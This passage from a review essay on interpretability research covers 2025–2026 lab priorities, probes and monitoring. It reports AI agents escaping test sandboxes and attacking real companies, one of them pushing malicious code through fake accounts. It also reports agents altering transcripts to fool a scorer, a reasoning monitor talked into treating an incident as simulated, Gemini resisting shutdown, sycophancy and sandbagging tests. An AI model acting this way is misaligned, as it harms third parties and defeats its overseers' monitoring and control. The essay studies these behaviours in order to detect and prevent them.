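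The autoencoder also described some of the model's answers to later questions as justifications for carrying on. Such descriptions appeared consistently in 103 (about 4%) of the 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. As Anthropic points out, these descriptions may not reveal a hidden motive. The model was arguing that its situation was simulated, and would probably have carried on, so they could be a fair summary of what it wrote.

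Researchers ran a similar check on an unreleased research model that had broken into other companies' systems. They asked the model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder consistently described 10 of the 210 as rationalisations. For comparison, its descriptions showed no reliable sign of rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If those answers came from the same question, though, there were only about 15, so fewer than one would be expected to show the sign at the same rate.

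Anthropic called the white-box results for Mythos 5 "inconclusive on their own" and said it trusted the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions most. It changed its view of the incidents, concluding that the models had been reckless and had read evidence in a biased way. It also added tests to its pre-release checks, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. The experiments with text would probably have led to the same decisions. Text was clearly enough for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs with activity against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

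Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript and gave the evaluation group METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent review. This partly addresses the concern that companies choose what to report, because outsiders can test other explanations of the same events.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations.

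During long tasks, models periodically replace their history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI investigators Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary to add evidence that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue in a simulated environment. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

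The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the developer was an AI, though human programmers routinely use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the model's behaviour, written reasoning and answers to direct questions supported "motivated reasoning" as an explanation. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about the PyPI incident.

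Newer models attacked much less often in both sets of tests, but the two organisations disagreed about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought better alignment training might have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of its analysis because the model recognised simulations too often. Text may not settle the question. Anthropic's researchers faced the same problem with Sonnet 4.5, and steering against test awareness would be a natural way to study it here. It would need the same controls, and the same caution about what else the vector might change.

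### Monitoring live traffic

Companies also need to catch dangerous behaviour while it is happening. They often have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards, it found that the monitor would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's arguments convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

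A probe on the activations cannot be persuaded in this way, but it might also have missed the incident. If the model had largely convinced itself, a probe for dishonesty might have found little to detect. Other defences would have worked without a probe. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and that the cybersecurity filters on its released models would have blocked the attack.

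Probes have been more useful against people who misuse models, mainly because they need so little computation. The model has already computed its activations, so a linear probe on 4,000 of them needs only about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a separate classifier with a billion parameters needs about a billion.

Because probes take little compute, a system can check every request with a probe and send only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. For example, if 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the probe catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the classifier has to read only about 10,100 requests, or roughly 1% of the total. If the classifier then wrongly rejects 1% of the harmless requests it sees, about 100 harmless requests are refused, compared with about 10,000 if the probe were used alone.

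In January 2026 Anthropic described a system of this kind that combines linear probes with separate classifiers. It used about one-fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that checked every exchange in full, though the probes account for only part of that saving. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. That figure does not measure how many harmful requests get through, which is much harder to determine because nobody has labelled the live traffic.

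The same month, Google DeepMind reported on probes for detecting when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Probes that worked well on short inputs often failed on long ones, where a small harmful part can go undetected among thousands of harmless tokens. New designs that give more weight to the strongest signals helped, and combining a probe with a language model gave good accuracy with little compute. The work contributed to the probes that Google uses on Gemini.

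These are probably the clearest examples of white-box tools in everyday use. They are consistent with the earlier experiments, in which simple probes on activations did better than probes on SAE features. Marks would not count them as interpretability, though, because they serve only as classifiers.

### Problems that needed no look inside

DeepMind's interpretability team has also solved problems without examining a model's internals. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that several models had interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. Some people saw this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro by reading its reasoning, which suggested that the model was trying to finish its task and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. When they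 rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

Gemini's response to a clearer instruction was better evidence than its written reasoning alone, because a model's account of its own motives may be wrong. If Gemini had wanted to survive for its own sake, the instruction should not have been enough to stop it from resisting shutdown, at least in this simple setting. The test explained the behaviour that had worried people, and took far less time than a circuit analysis would have. It does not show that other models, or Gemini in other situations, would accept a shutdown.

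OpenAI also dealt with GPT-4o's sycophancy, a case Potts discusses, without using interpretability. The company withdrew the sycophantic update within days of releasing it in April 2025. It traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the model's good results on other tests. A behavioural test for sycophancy would have been the obvious remedy.

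### Learning from what models know

A model may also contain knowledge that people don't have, and some researchers use interpretability to extract it. In the best-known example, Schut and colleagues looked for directions in the activations of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, that separated its chosen line of play from a weaker alternative. They treated each direction as a concept, and kept only the concepts that they could teach to another neural network and that did not already seem to appear in human games.

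The researchers then tested the concepts on four leading grandmasters. Each tried to solve chess positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions involving the same concept. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. The test was unusually direct because the players had to use what they had learned.

The study of grandmasters was very small and had no comparison group that practised with other material. Strong players had been learning from AlphaZero's published games for years. A useful comparison would give some grandmasters ordinary AlphaZero positions and the same amount of study time. This would show whether concepts found inside the network teach players anything they cannot learn from its games.

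In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire and Prima Mente, which builds AI models for biology, applied the same idea to Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had trained a large model on the fragments of DNA that circulate in blood, and the model could help distinguish people with the disease from those without it. The researchers found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. They then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths and reported that it also worked on a separate group of patients.

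Doctors could use a test based on fragment length without the original model, and biologists can investigate the idea with ordinary methods. They might also have thought of it without interpretability, since cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect tumours. Studying the model gave them a reason to try the same measurement for Alzheimer's.

The result on a separate group of patients is better evidence than good performance on the original data, but it is far from a clinical test. Fragment lengths also depend on how people collect and store blood. If clinics handled samples from patients and healthy volunteers differently, a classifier could learn to recognise the handling, much as Marks's X-ray classifier did with the hospital. Only larger studies with samples collected in the same way can show whether fragment length is a reliable sign of the disease.

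## How laboratories and safety organisations changed their stated priorities

Between March 2025 and December 2026, several of the best-known interpretability organisations said they wanted results they could use soon. These statements are good evidence of leaders' priorities but weaker evidence of what staff worked on. In some cases the work had changed long before the announcement.

### Different plans in the spring of 2025

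Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority in March 2025. Google DeepMind later explained that the team thought SAEs were good at turning up things nobody expected, but not useful enough to justify how much work the whole field was putting into them. This was a fairly narrow decision, because a team could reach that conclusion and still hope to understand whole models by some other method.

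A month later, Anthropic seemed to be moving in the opposite direction. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track towards an "MRI for AI". He imagined a checkup that would probably find many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, change its training to fix any problems, and scan it again. Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

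Amodei called for faster interpretability research because he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. The scanner, at 5 to 10 years from April 2025, would arrive between 2030 and 2035. He hoped that controls on chip exports would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability mature. But adding two years to 2027 gives only 2029, so on these estimates the scanner would arrive too late unless research sped up.

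Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most 3% of Sonnet's concepts. Researchers had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, but Amodei expected there to be millions. One of the traced circuits runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

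Amodei wrote that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, they would still face the question "So what?", and he offered Anthropic's auditing game as the start of an answer. He also said that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. Anthropic therefore already cared about practical uses in 2025. Its plan differed from DeepMind's later one mainly because Amodei expected those uses to come from a much fuller map of the model.

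### Google DeepMind's procedure

Nanda and seven colleagues published their pragmatic vision for interpretability on 1 December 2025, describing how their work had changed over the previous year. For example, they had already investigated why Gemini interfered with its own shutdown. Much of the document is advice to other researchers.

They recommend starting from a long-term goal, which they call a North Star. Nanda explained in a talk that his team looks for one by listing everything it could do to help things go well with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The team narrows the list first to the items that seem essential, then to those where interpretability researchers have some advantage, and finally to those it can study on today's models. One such goal is to make future models believe that nobody is testing them, so that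 tests show how the models really behave.

Researchers need a proxy task because the models that matter most don't exist yet. They should ask whether success at the task would make them believe they had come closer to the goal. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test. The team wrote that a perfect reconstruction would be fantastic but is highly unrealistic, and nobody knows what a slightly smaller error is worth. Nanda doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve such measures. Finding the hidden goal in an auditing game is a better proxy. So is testing a prediction about why a model does something, as long as the answer matters for safety.

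The next step is to try the easy methods: rewriting the prompt, reading the chain of thought, prefilling, probing and steering. The team admits to a bias towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques, and thinks this bias is common in the field. It wants people to try simple methods even on problems they chose because they expected only special tools to work. Developing a new method makes sense once the standard ones have failed on a good proxy task. The team doesn't mind how complicated the new method is if it does better.

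Nanda's team sets time limits for projects that start from curiosity instead of a task. In one such project, the team had recently been exploring records from Gemini 3's training simply because they contained a lot of strange behaviour. Researchers on these projects check every few days whether they have found anything interesting, and the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. When the agreed time runs out, the researchers should show that their discovery helps with some objective task. If they can't, they may set only one more deadline.

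Researchers may choose that task after making the discovery, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a worthless finding has a 5% chance of appearing to help with any given task. Someone who tries ten unrelated tasks then has about a 40% chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The time limit can still stop people from spending months on an unproductive idea, but a success on a task chosen after the discovery is weak evidence until it is repeated.

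Finally, researchers have to check that improving the proxy still brings them closer to the goal. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. The team's example is a lie detector that only catches explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could do extremely well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team advises researchers to look for flaws in their own results, test them on different data, and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal.

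The team also holds work on toy models, GPT-2 small and model organisms to a higher standard, because the quirks of these models may not carry over to the most advanced ones. Auditing games depend on model organisms, so this caution applies to one of the team's own favourite proxies. The caution seems justified, given how much the results of Szablewski and colleagues depended on how they trained each model.

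### How far this stretches the word "interpretability"

Nanda thinks interpretability researchers have two main advantages. They know how to work with a model's internals, and they are used to investigating carefully why a model does what it does. A project can draw on either one without the other:

| | Researchers want to understand the behaviour | Researchers only want to detect or change it |
|---|---|---|
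| **They use internals** | Tracing a circuit; comparing training snapshots with an SAE | Probes that flag misuse; steering against test awareness |
| **They don't use internals** | Finding out from its reasoning and prompts why Gemini resisted shutdown | Most other safety work |

Ambitious interpretability uses two advantages together. DeepMind's team now also works on projects that use only one of them, and suggests that people whose projects use neither should perhaps do something else. The team acknowledges that this scope is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and does not much mind what it is called.

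The name matters to anyone trying to measure the shift. If a team moved half of its projects away from studying how networks compute, it would still have the same number of people working in "interpretability".

### Whom the advice was for

DeepMind's team changed its priorities partly because models had become capable enough to show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising that they were being tested, and because it thought AGI could plausibly arrive fairly soon. The team was also disappointed with the field's progress. Researchers had produced some useful results, but with a very incomplete understanding of models. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, though the team could not rule out that it would work with more time and investment.

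Nanda's main example was the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. He said that the ambitious work had been useless there, and that subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another had worked. This is somewhat unfair to SAEs, which had helped the researchers see what changed during training. But his argument only requires that a very simple method can be enough, and the audit does show that.

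The team limited its advice to the next researcher deciding what to work on. Its members agreed that some of the field should ideally keep doing basic science out of curiosity, but disagreed about how much. They expected too many people to do such work because so many researchers enjoy it, so they thought the next person should probably do something more practical.

This argument depends on how other researchers divide their work. Suppose the best division of 100 researchers is 50 on basic science and 50 on practical problems. If 80 are doing basic science, the next person should choose a practical problem, but if so many switch that only 30 remain, the same reasoning favours basic science. DeepMind's team gave no count of how many researchers were doing each kind of work in 2025, and by the end of 2026 Anthropic had also moved toward practical work, so someone choosing a project now can't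 assume that the old balance still holds.

### A looser way of working

DeepMind's team contrasted its method with that of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which it admired. Lindsey helped the team describe the differences. His group starts with an odd behaviour or an interesting question, such as what a model's "assistant" character consists of, and tries features, probes, steering and prefilling until it works out what is going on. The discovery often leads to a practical use, but the group usually doesn't have one in mind while exploring.

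Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before that, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's researchers thought his group had good reasons for working with fewer safeguards against wasted effort, but expected that most of their readers did not have such reasons.

The disagreement is mostly about when to test an idea. Testing after two weeks can keep a team from spending two months on a bad idea, but it will sometimes lead the team to drop a good one that needed that long. The better policy depends on how well researchers can recognise a promising idea without a test. If DeepMind is right that few people can, its advice to test early is sensible for most researchers, even though the group it described as unusually successful doesn't follow it.

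### Goodfire and Transluce

Goodfire, the company behind the Alzheimer's work, has presented interpretability as a kind of engineering. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho compares building AI with writing ordinary software, where programmers can trace an error to a line of code and fix it. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually have to retrain it on different data and hope that this solves the problem. Ho wants tools that trace bad behaviour to particular parts of a model and particular training data, and let developers edit the model directly.

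Ho's larger aim is "intentional design", in which developers deliberately shape a model's internal representations during training. This goes further than auditing, which only looks for problems in an existing model. He also wants to compare models before and after a change in training, much as programmers compare two versions of a file, so that developers can notice differences they had not thought to test for.

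Ho gives the example of GPT-4o's sycophancy. He suggests that good debugging tools might have helped OpenAI follow up on its testers' doubts, though nobody has shown that they would have. The argument is stronger for faults that are harder to describe than flattery, because nobody would know what test to write for them.

Goodfire still pursues ambitious research. Ho describes the goal as a fundamental science of neural networks and says that reaching it will take breakthroughs in understanding how models represent and process information. He is hopeful partly because researchers can measure every part of a neural network and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with a living thing. He thinks practical tools and deep understanding depend on each other. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but the position is coherent, and it means that an organisation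 can emphasise practical use without giving up on understanding.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has moved further from the study of mechanisms. When it launched in 2024, its work included using AI to describe individual neurons. Its website now highlights evaluations, incident investigations, and training models for oversight. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan to train an AI system to answer questions about another model, such as whether that model has a goal it would deny when asked.

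The system would turn each question into a short program. Suppose someone wants to know when a model deliberately does badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In Steinhardt's example, the program generates 20 tasks of some kind and gives each to the model twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without. Another model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10. If the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program counts this as sandbagging. The system's job is to predict which kinds of task will produce that result:

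P(kind of task | gap > 1.5)

A good prediction could greatly reduce the searching needed. Suppose that only 1 in 100 kinds of task leads to sandbagging. Someone choosing at random would need to try about 100 kinds on average, which takes 4,000 answers at 40 per kind. If one in five of the system's suggestions were right, they would need to try only about five kinds, or 200 answers.

The programs can also steer the model, retrain it or read its activations. The plan therefore uses white-box tools, but it doesn't require anyone to explain how the model computes anything. Steinhardt thinks such a program can express any well-defined question about a model. He also points out that the training data can never be wrong, because running a program always shows its true output.

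The program may still be a poor test of the question. For example, the label might make the model's answers more cautious in tone, and the rater might mistake caution for lack of skill. The system would then predict the gap accurately but be wrong about sandbagging. Steinhardt intends people to run the code and examine the data, which would catch some of these mistakes. The plan was at an early stage in July 2026, and he expected many of its details to change.

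### OpenAI and its outside assessors

OpenAI's position is less clear. Its researchers have continued to do ambitious work, including training models in which most of the weights are zero so that the circuits are easier to trace. But the company seems not to have used interpretability in its most serious investigation of 2026.

That July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from the isolated systems meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either.

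The missing words do not prove that nobody looked inside the model, but METR also wrote that it could not run the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't run it either. The investigators relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter the transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

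Henry takes this as a reason to develop tools that read activations, which are harder for a model to edit than a transcript. OpenAI said that the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Both can be right, since a text monitor might have caught this incident but could miss a later one in which the agents are better at hiding what they did.

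On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using the models' internals to find and fix problems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
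| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no payment |

Only Goodfire's assessment centres on interpretability. OpenAI says the assessment's main aims are monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment, and that Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the related question of whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

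NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about internal models. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, though Transluce can say publicly whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

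Goodfire's independence is a separate concern. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks to acquire or partner with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that the price would have been over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He welcomes the extra work on interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

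An assessment that mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers is a weak independent check on the company, but it is better evidence of demand for interpretability. If OpenAI wants help understanding its training runs and was willing to discuss buying a firm that offers it, its leaders probably expect interpretability to be useful. The assessments have only just begun, so no one yet knows whether it will be.

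### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's announcement came on 3 December 2026, 20 months after Amodei's essay. Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that over the previous year it had moved substantially towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This horizon is much shorter than Amodei's 5 to 10 years, but it is for choosing projects, while he was estimating when the whole scanner would be ready.

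Lindsey's first reason is that present-day safety work needs interpretability. DeepMind's team had given more weight to what its earlier research had failed to deliver. Anthropic's team points to what happened to the models.

Monitorability, meaning how much someone can learn about a model's intentions from what it writes, has declined in some newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind's researchers had warned of this possibility in December 2025, calling chain-of-thought monitoring surprisingly helpful but fragile, because a change in training could break it by accident.

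Such monitoring works when a model has to write down the steps of a complicated attack to carry it out, because a monitor can then read them. As the model learns to do more of the planning in its activations, it can take a growing range of harmful actions without a written plan. The result for Mythos 5.2 shows what the model can do, not that it has hidden anything. But a safety argument that relies on the model's need to write things down gets weaker as its ability to plan without writing grows, whatever its intentions are.

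This gives white-box monitoring a clear purpose, but Anthropic does not consider the tools reliable enough to be its main defence. It uses them to catch some of what other monitors miss. In early December 2026, its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 looked very distant.

Lindsey's next reason is the growing number of incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team has put significant effort into investigating these incidents, and argues that understanding them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. That question suits interpretability researchers, but in the cases Anthropic has published, experiments with text answered most of it. Under DeepMind's table of advantages, much of this work counts as careful investigation that doesn't require examining a model's internals.

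The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. This depends on generalisation, which is how a model applies what it has learned to new situations. Suppose developers reward a model for persisting with difficult programming tasks. It might learn to be patient, or it might learn to get around obstacles, including rules. Both lessons fit the training examples, and the difference may appear only later, when a rule stands in the way. A tool that could distinguish the two lessons during training would let developers act before an incident.

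For this reason the team is keeping some basic science on how models generalise and on what Lindsey calls model cognition. The older programme tried to describe a model's smallest parts and build up from there, whereas the new work studies cognition "at different levels of abstraction". Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended a similar approach, urging researchers to begin with patterns across the whole system.

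### Staffing and output

Few public figures show how many people worked on each kind of project before and after these announcements, so their effect is hard to test directly. Anthropic estimated that there were about 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability in April 2024, and in 2025 Ho guessed that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world. The field has probably grown, but the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of work, and neither counts researchers on ambitious and practical projects separately.

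Publication counts are easier to find but not much more helpful. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 35 posts from its interpretability team, 50 from alignment and 39 from the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. These are running totals, so they can't show a change of direction. They may also leave out some of the practical work. The reports on Mythos 5's incidents are presented as alignment assessments, and if Anthropic counts them under alignment, the interpretability team's total doesn't include its work on them.

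In October 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* carried papers on whether models can observe their own internal states and on the geometry a model uses for a counting task, along with a short update on features for visual patterns. In May 2026, Anthropic published a note on how to predict which features will steer a model's behaviour, and in June it followed with a new type of sparse autoencoder (SAE). The company was therefore still publishing work on SAEs well into the year its priorities changed.

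The October 2026 update from Anthropic shows why it can be hard to sort such work into basic and practical. It improves a tool called the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how small changes in one set of quantities affect another. The original lens averages these tables over a large number of positions in text, but some positions give very noisy results that spoil the average. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian J_k for each, and combines them with learned weights w_k:

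J = Σ w_k J_k

In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. If nine clusters gave a reading of 1 for some concept and a tenth gave −9, the plain average would be zero, and the concept would seem to be absent. Giving the tenth cluster no weight and the others one-ninth each restores the reading to 1. The real calculation is more complicated, but the benefit is similar. In Anthropic's tests, the new lens revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one.

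The paper could count as research into understanding models or as research for practical use, depending on who reads it. The lens could show a reader interested in how models think that "Texas" appears between "Dallas" and "Austin", and it could also help someone monitoring a model look for a step missing from its chain of thought.

The work on the lens and the new autoencoder came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The notes show that the older line of research continues at Anthropic, but not how much of the permanent staff's time it takes.

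DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would use whatever method works. Its published work includes an explanation of Gemini's behaviour that didn't require examining the model's internals, and probes that contributed to Google's monitoring of misuse. Both projects fit the announcement well, but they don't show how many DeepMind researchers, if any, are still trying to work out how a whole network computes.

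## Publication and funding incentives

A laboratory can assign its staff to different research. Academics have more freedom, but they need conferences to accept their papers, colleagues to cite them and funders to pay for the work. If these groups reward new methods more than usable tools, academics may be slow to follow Google DeepMind and Anthropic toward practical use. The public evidence on publication is fairly detailed, though most of it describes papers from before 2025. The evidence on funding is more recent, but there is much less of it.

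### How other researchers use interpretability papers

Critics have long complained that interpretability research has little effect on how people build language models. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tested this for natural language processing (NLP). They started with every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and added every paper that cited these or was cited by them, for a total of 185,384. A classifier used titles and abstracts to sort the added papers by subject. In two checks against papers with known labels, it was right 78% and 88% of the time.

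The researchers calculated the chance that a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random paper on another subject from the same year. They didn't compare average citation counts because a few famous papers can distort an average. For example, suppose three interpretability papers have 2, 5 and 9 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 4 and 30. The translation papers have the higher average, but the interpretability paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs, or 56%.

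In 2023, the figure for interpretability against machine translation was 57.1%. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year. Most of the citations came from outside the subfield, although the same was true of other subjects. The number of interpretability papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any subject tracked. So academics had a good reason to write interpretability papers, whether or not anyone could use the results.

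Most citations to the influential papers were for background. To find cases of stronger influence, Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from other subfields that the search engine Semantic Scholar had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of them proposed new methods. This is evidence that interpretability research can lead to better models, but the proportion applies only to these highly influenced papers, not to all citing papers. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability work.

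The team also surveyed 138 people in the spring of 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five considered it important. Most thought that NLP would still have progressed over the previous five years without it, but more slowly. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, gave it less credit for that progress than others did. They may have known its weaknesses better, or been judging the average paper while outsiders had seen only the best ones.

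When the researchers asked what was missing, the most common answer, in 25% of responses, was a unified understanding or a sense of the big picture. That answer is closer to the ambitious programme than to the pragmatic one. The next three complaints were about practical use, improvements to models, and findings that people could act on, and together they may have outnumbered the first. Several respondents objected to judging the field by its usefulness at all, including one who wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

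The respondents did not represent everyone who might use interpretability. PhD students made up 41% of them, and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. People who like interpretability were probably also more willing to answer a survey about it.

The study's broad definition of interpretability is a bigger problem when applying its results to mechanistic interpretability. Mosbach's team counted any paper that aimed at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside. Influential examples include datasets that test models for stereotypes and a study of how example answers in a prompt affect a model, neither of which requires looking at activations. The initial set also excluded papers from the large machine-learning conferences and from the websites where Anthropic and others published much of their mechanistic work. The study is therefore strong evidence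 that NLP researchers value careful analysis of models, but weak evidence about SAEs or circuits.

### A definition of actionable interpretability

Two members of Mosbach's team later joined a larger group that wanted to change how the field judges its work. The group's paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026), cites the earlier study as evidence that the influence of interpretability is mostly conceptual. Mosbach's team had described the study's findings as "a very positive view" of the research. Either description can fit the numbers, since most citations are for background but a fair number of closely related papers build on interpretability findings.

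Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its findings about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that people would not have taken without the finding. They score work on two dimensions:

- **Concreteness** is how precisely the researchers describe the action. Saying that a result "could inform safety research" scores very low, and giving exact instructions for a change to a model scores high.
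- **Validation** is how well they have tested whether the action helps. An untried suggestion scores low, and a careful comparison with a measurable result scores high.

A method for editing facts in language models scores high on both dimensions. It grew out of a 2021 paper in which Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers work like a memory, where a pattern in the text (the key) retrieves information (the value) that helps predict the next word. Orgad and colleagues, who include Geva, rate the 2021 paper low on both dimensions because it recommended no particular action.

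In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues turned the idea into a way of changing what a model says about one subject, such as where a famous building stands. Suppose a layer multiplies a key k by its weights W to retrieve a value, and someone wants it to retrieve v* instead. A simple version of the edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, while any key perpendicular to k retrieves the same value as before. Meng's team's method also accounts for how often different keys occur, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. The paper is very concrete because it specifies which weights to change and how. It scores high on validation because the team tested whether the edited model repeated the new fact when they reworded the question, and whether it still got related facts right.

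Geva's paper would have scored badly under the framework when it came out, and a reviewer who insisted on both dimensions might have rejected the idea that made Meng's method possible. Orgad and colleagues accept this difficulty. They call exploratory work "imperative" and want people to evaluate research by its actionability without requiring it of every paper.

The other difficulty is that an action can work even if part of the reasoning behind it is wrong. Meng's team had used a form of activation patching to find the layers where a model seemed to store facts, and then edited one of those layers. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the patching results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. The edit worked, but its success was not good evidence that the patching had found where the fact was stored. This weakens the claim, made by both Orgad's group and Marks, that practical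 success helps show a finding is real, because the success has to depend on that finding.

It can also be hard to tell whether people would have taken the same action without the interpretability findings. Orgad and colleagues list the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a concrete and validated example, but the model's written comments that it might be in a test might have been enough to persuade Anthropic that it needed more realistic tests.

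The framework covers more than safety. It includes a 2025 study in which Agia and colleagues estimated how much each human demonstration helped or harmed a robot's training. After removing the harmful demonstrations, they got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. By Casper's standard, this is useful engineering but not yet a net safety benefit. Orgad and colleagues recognize that some researchers think only safety matters and that others worry about helping to build more capable systems, but they deliberately count performance improvements as well.

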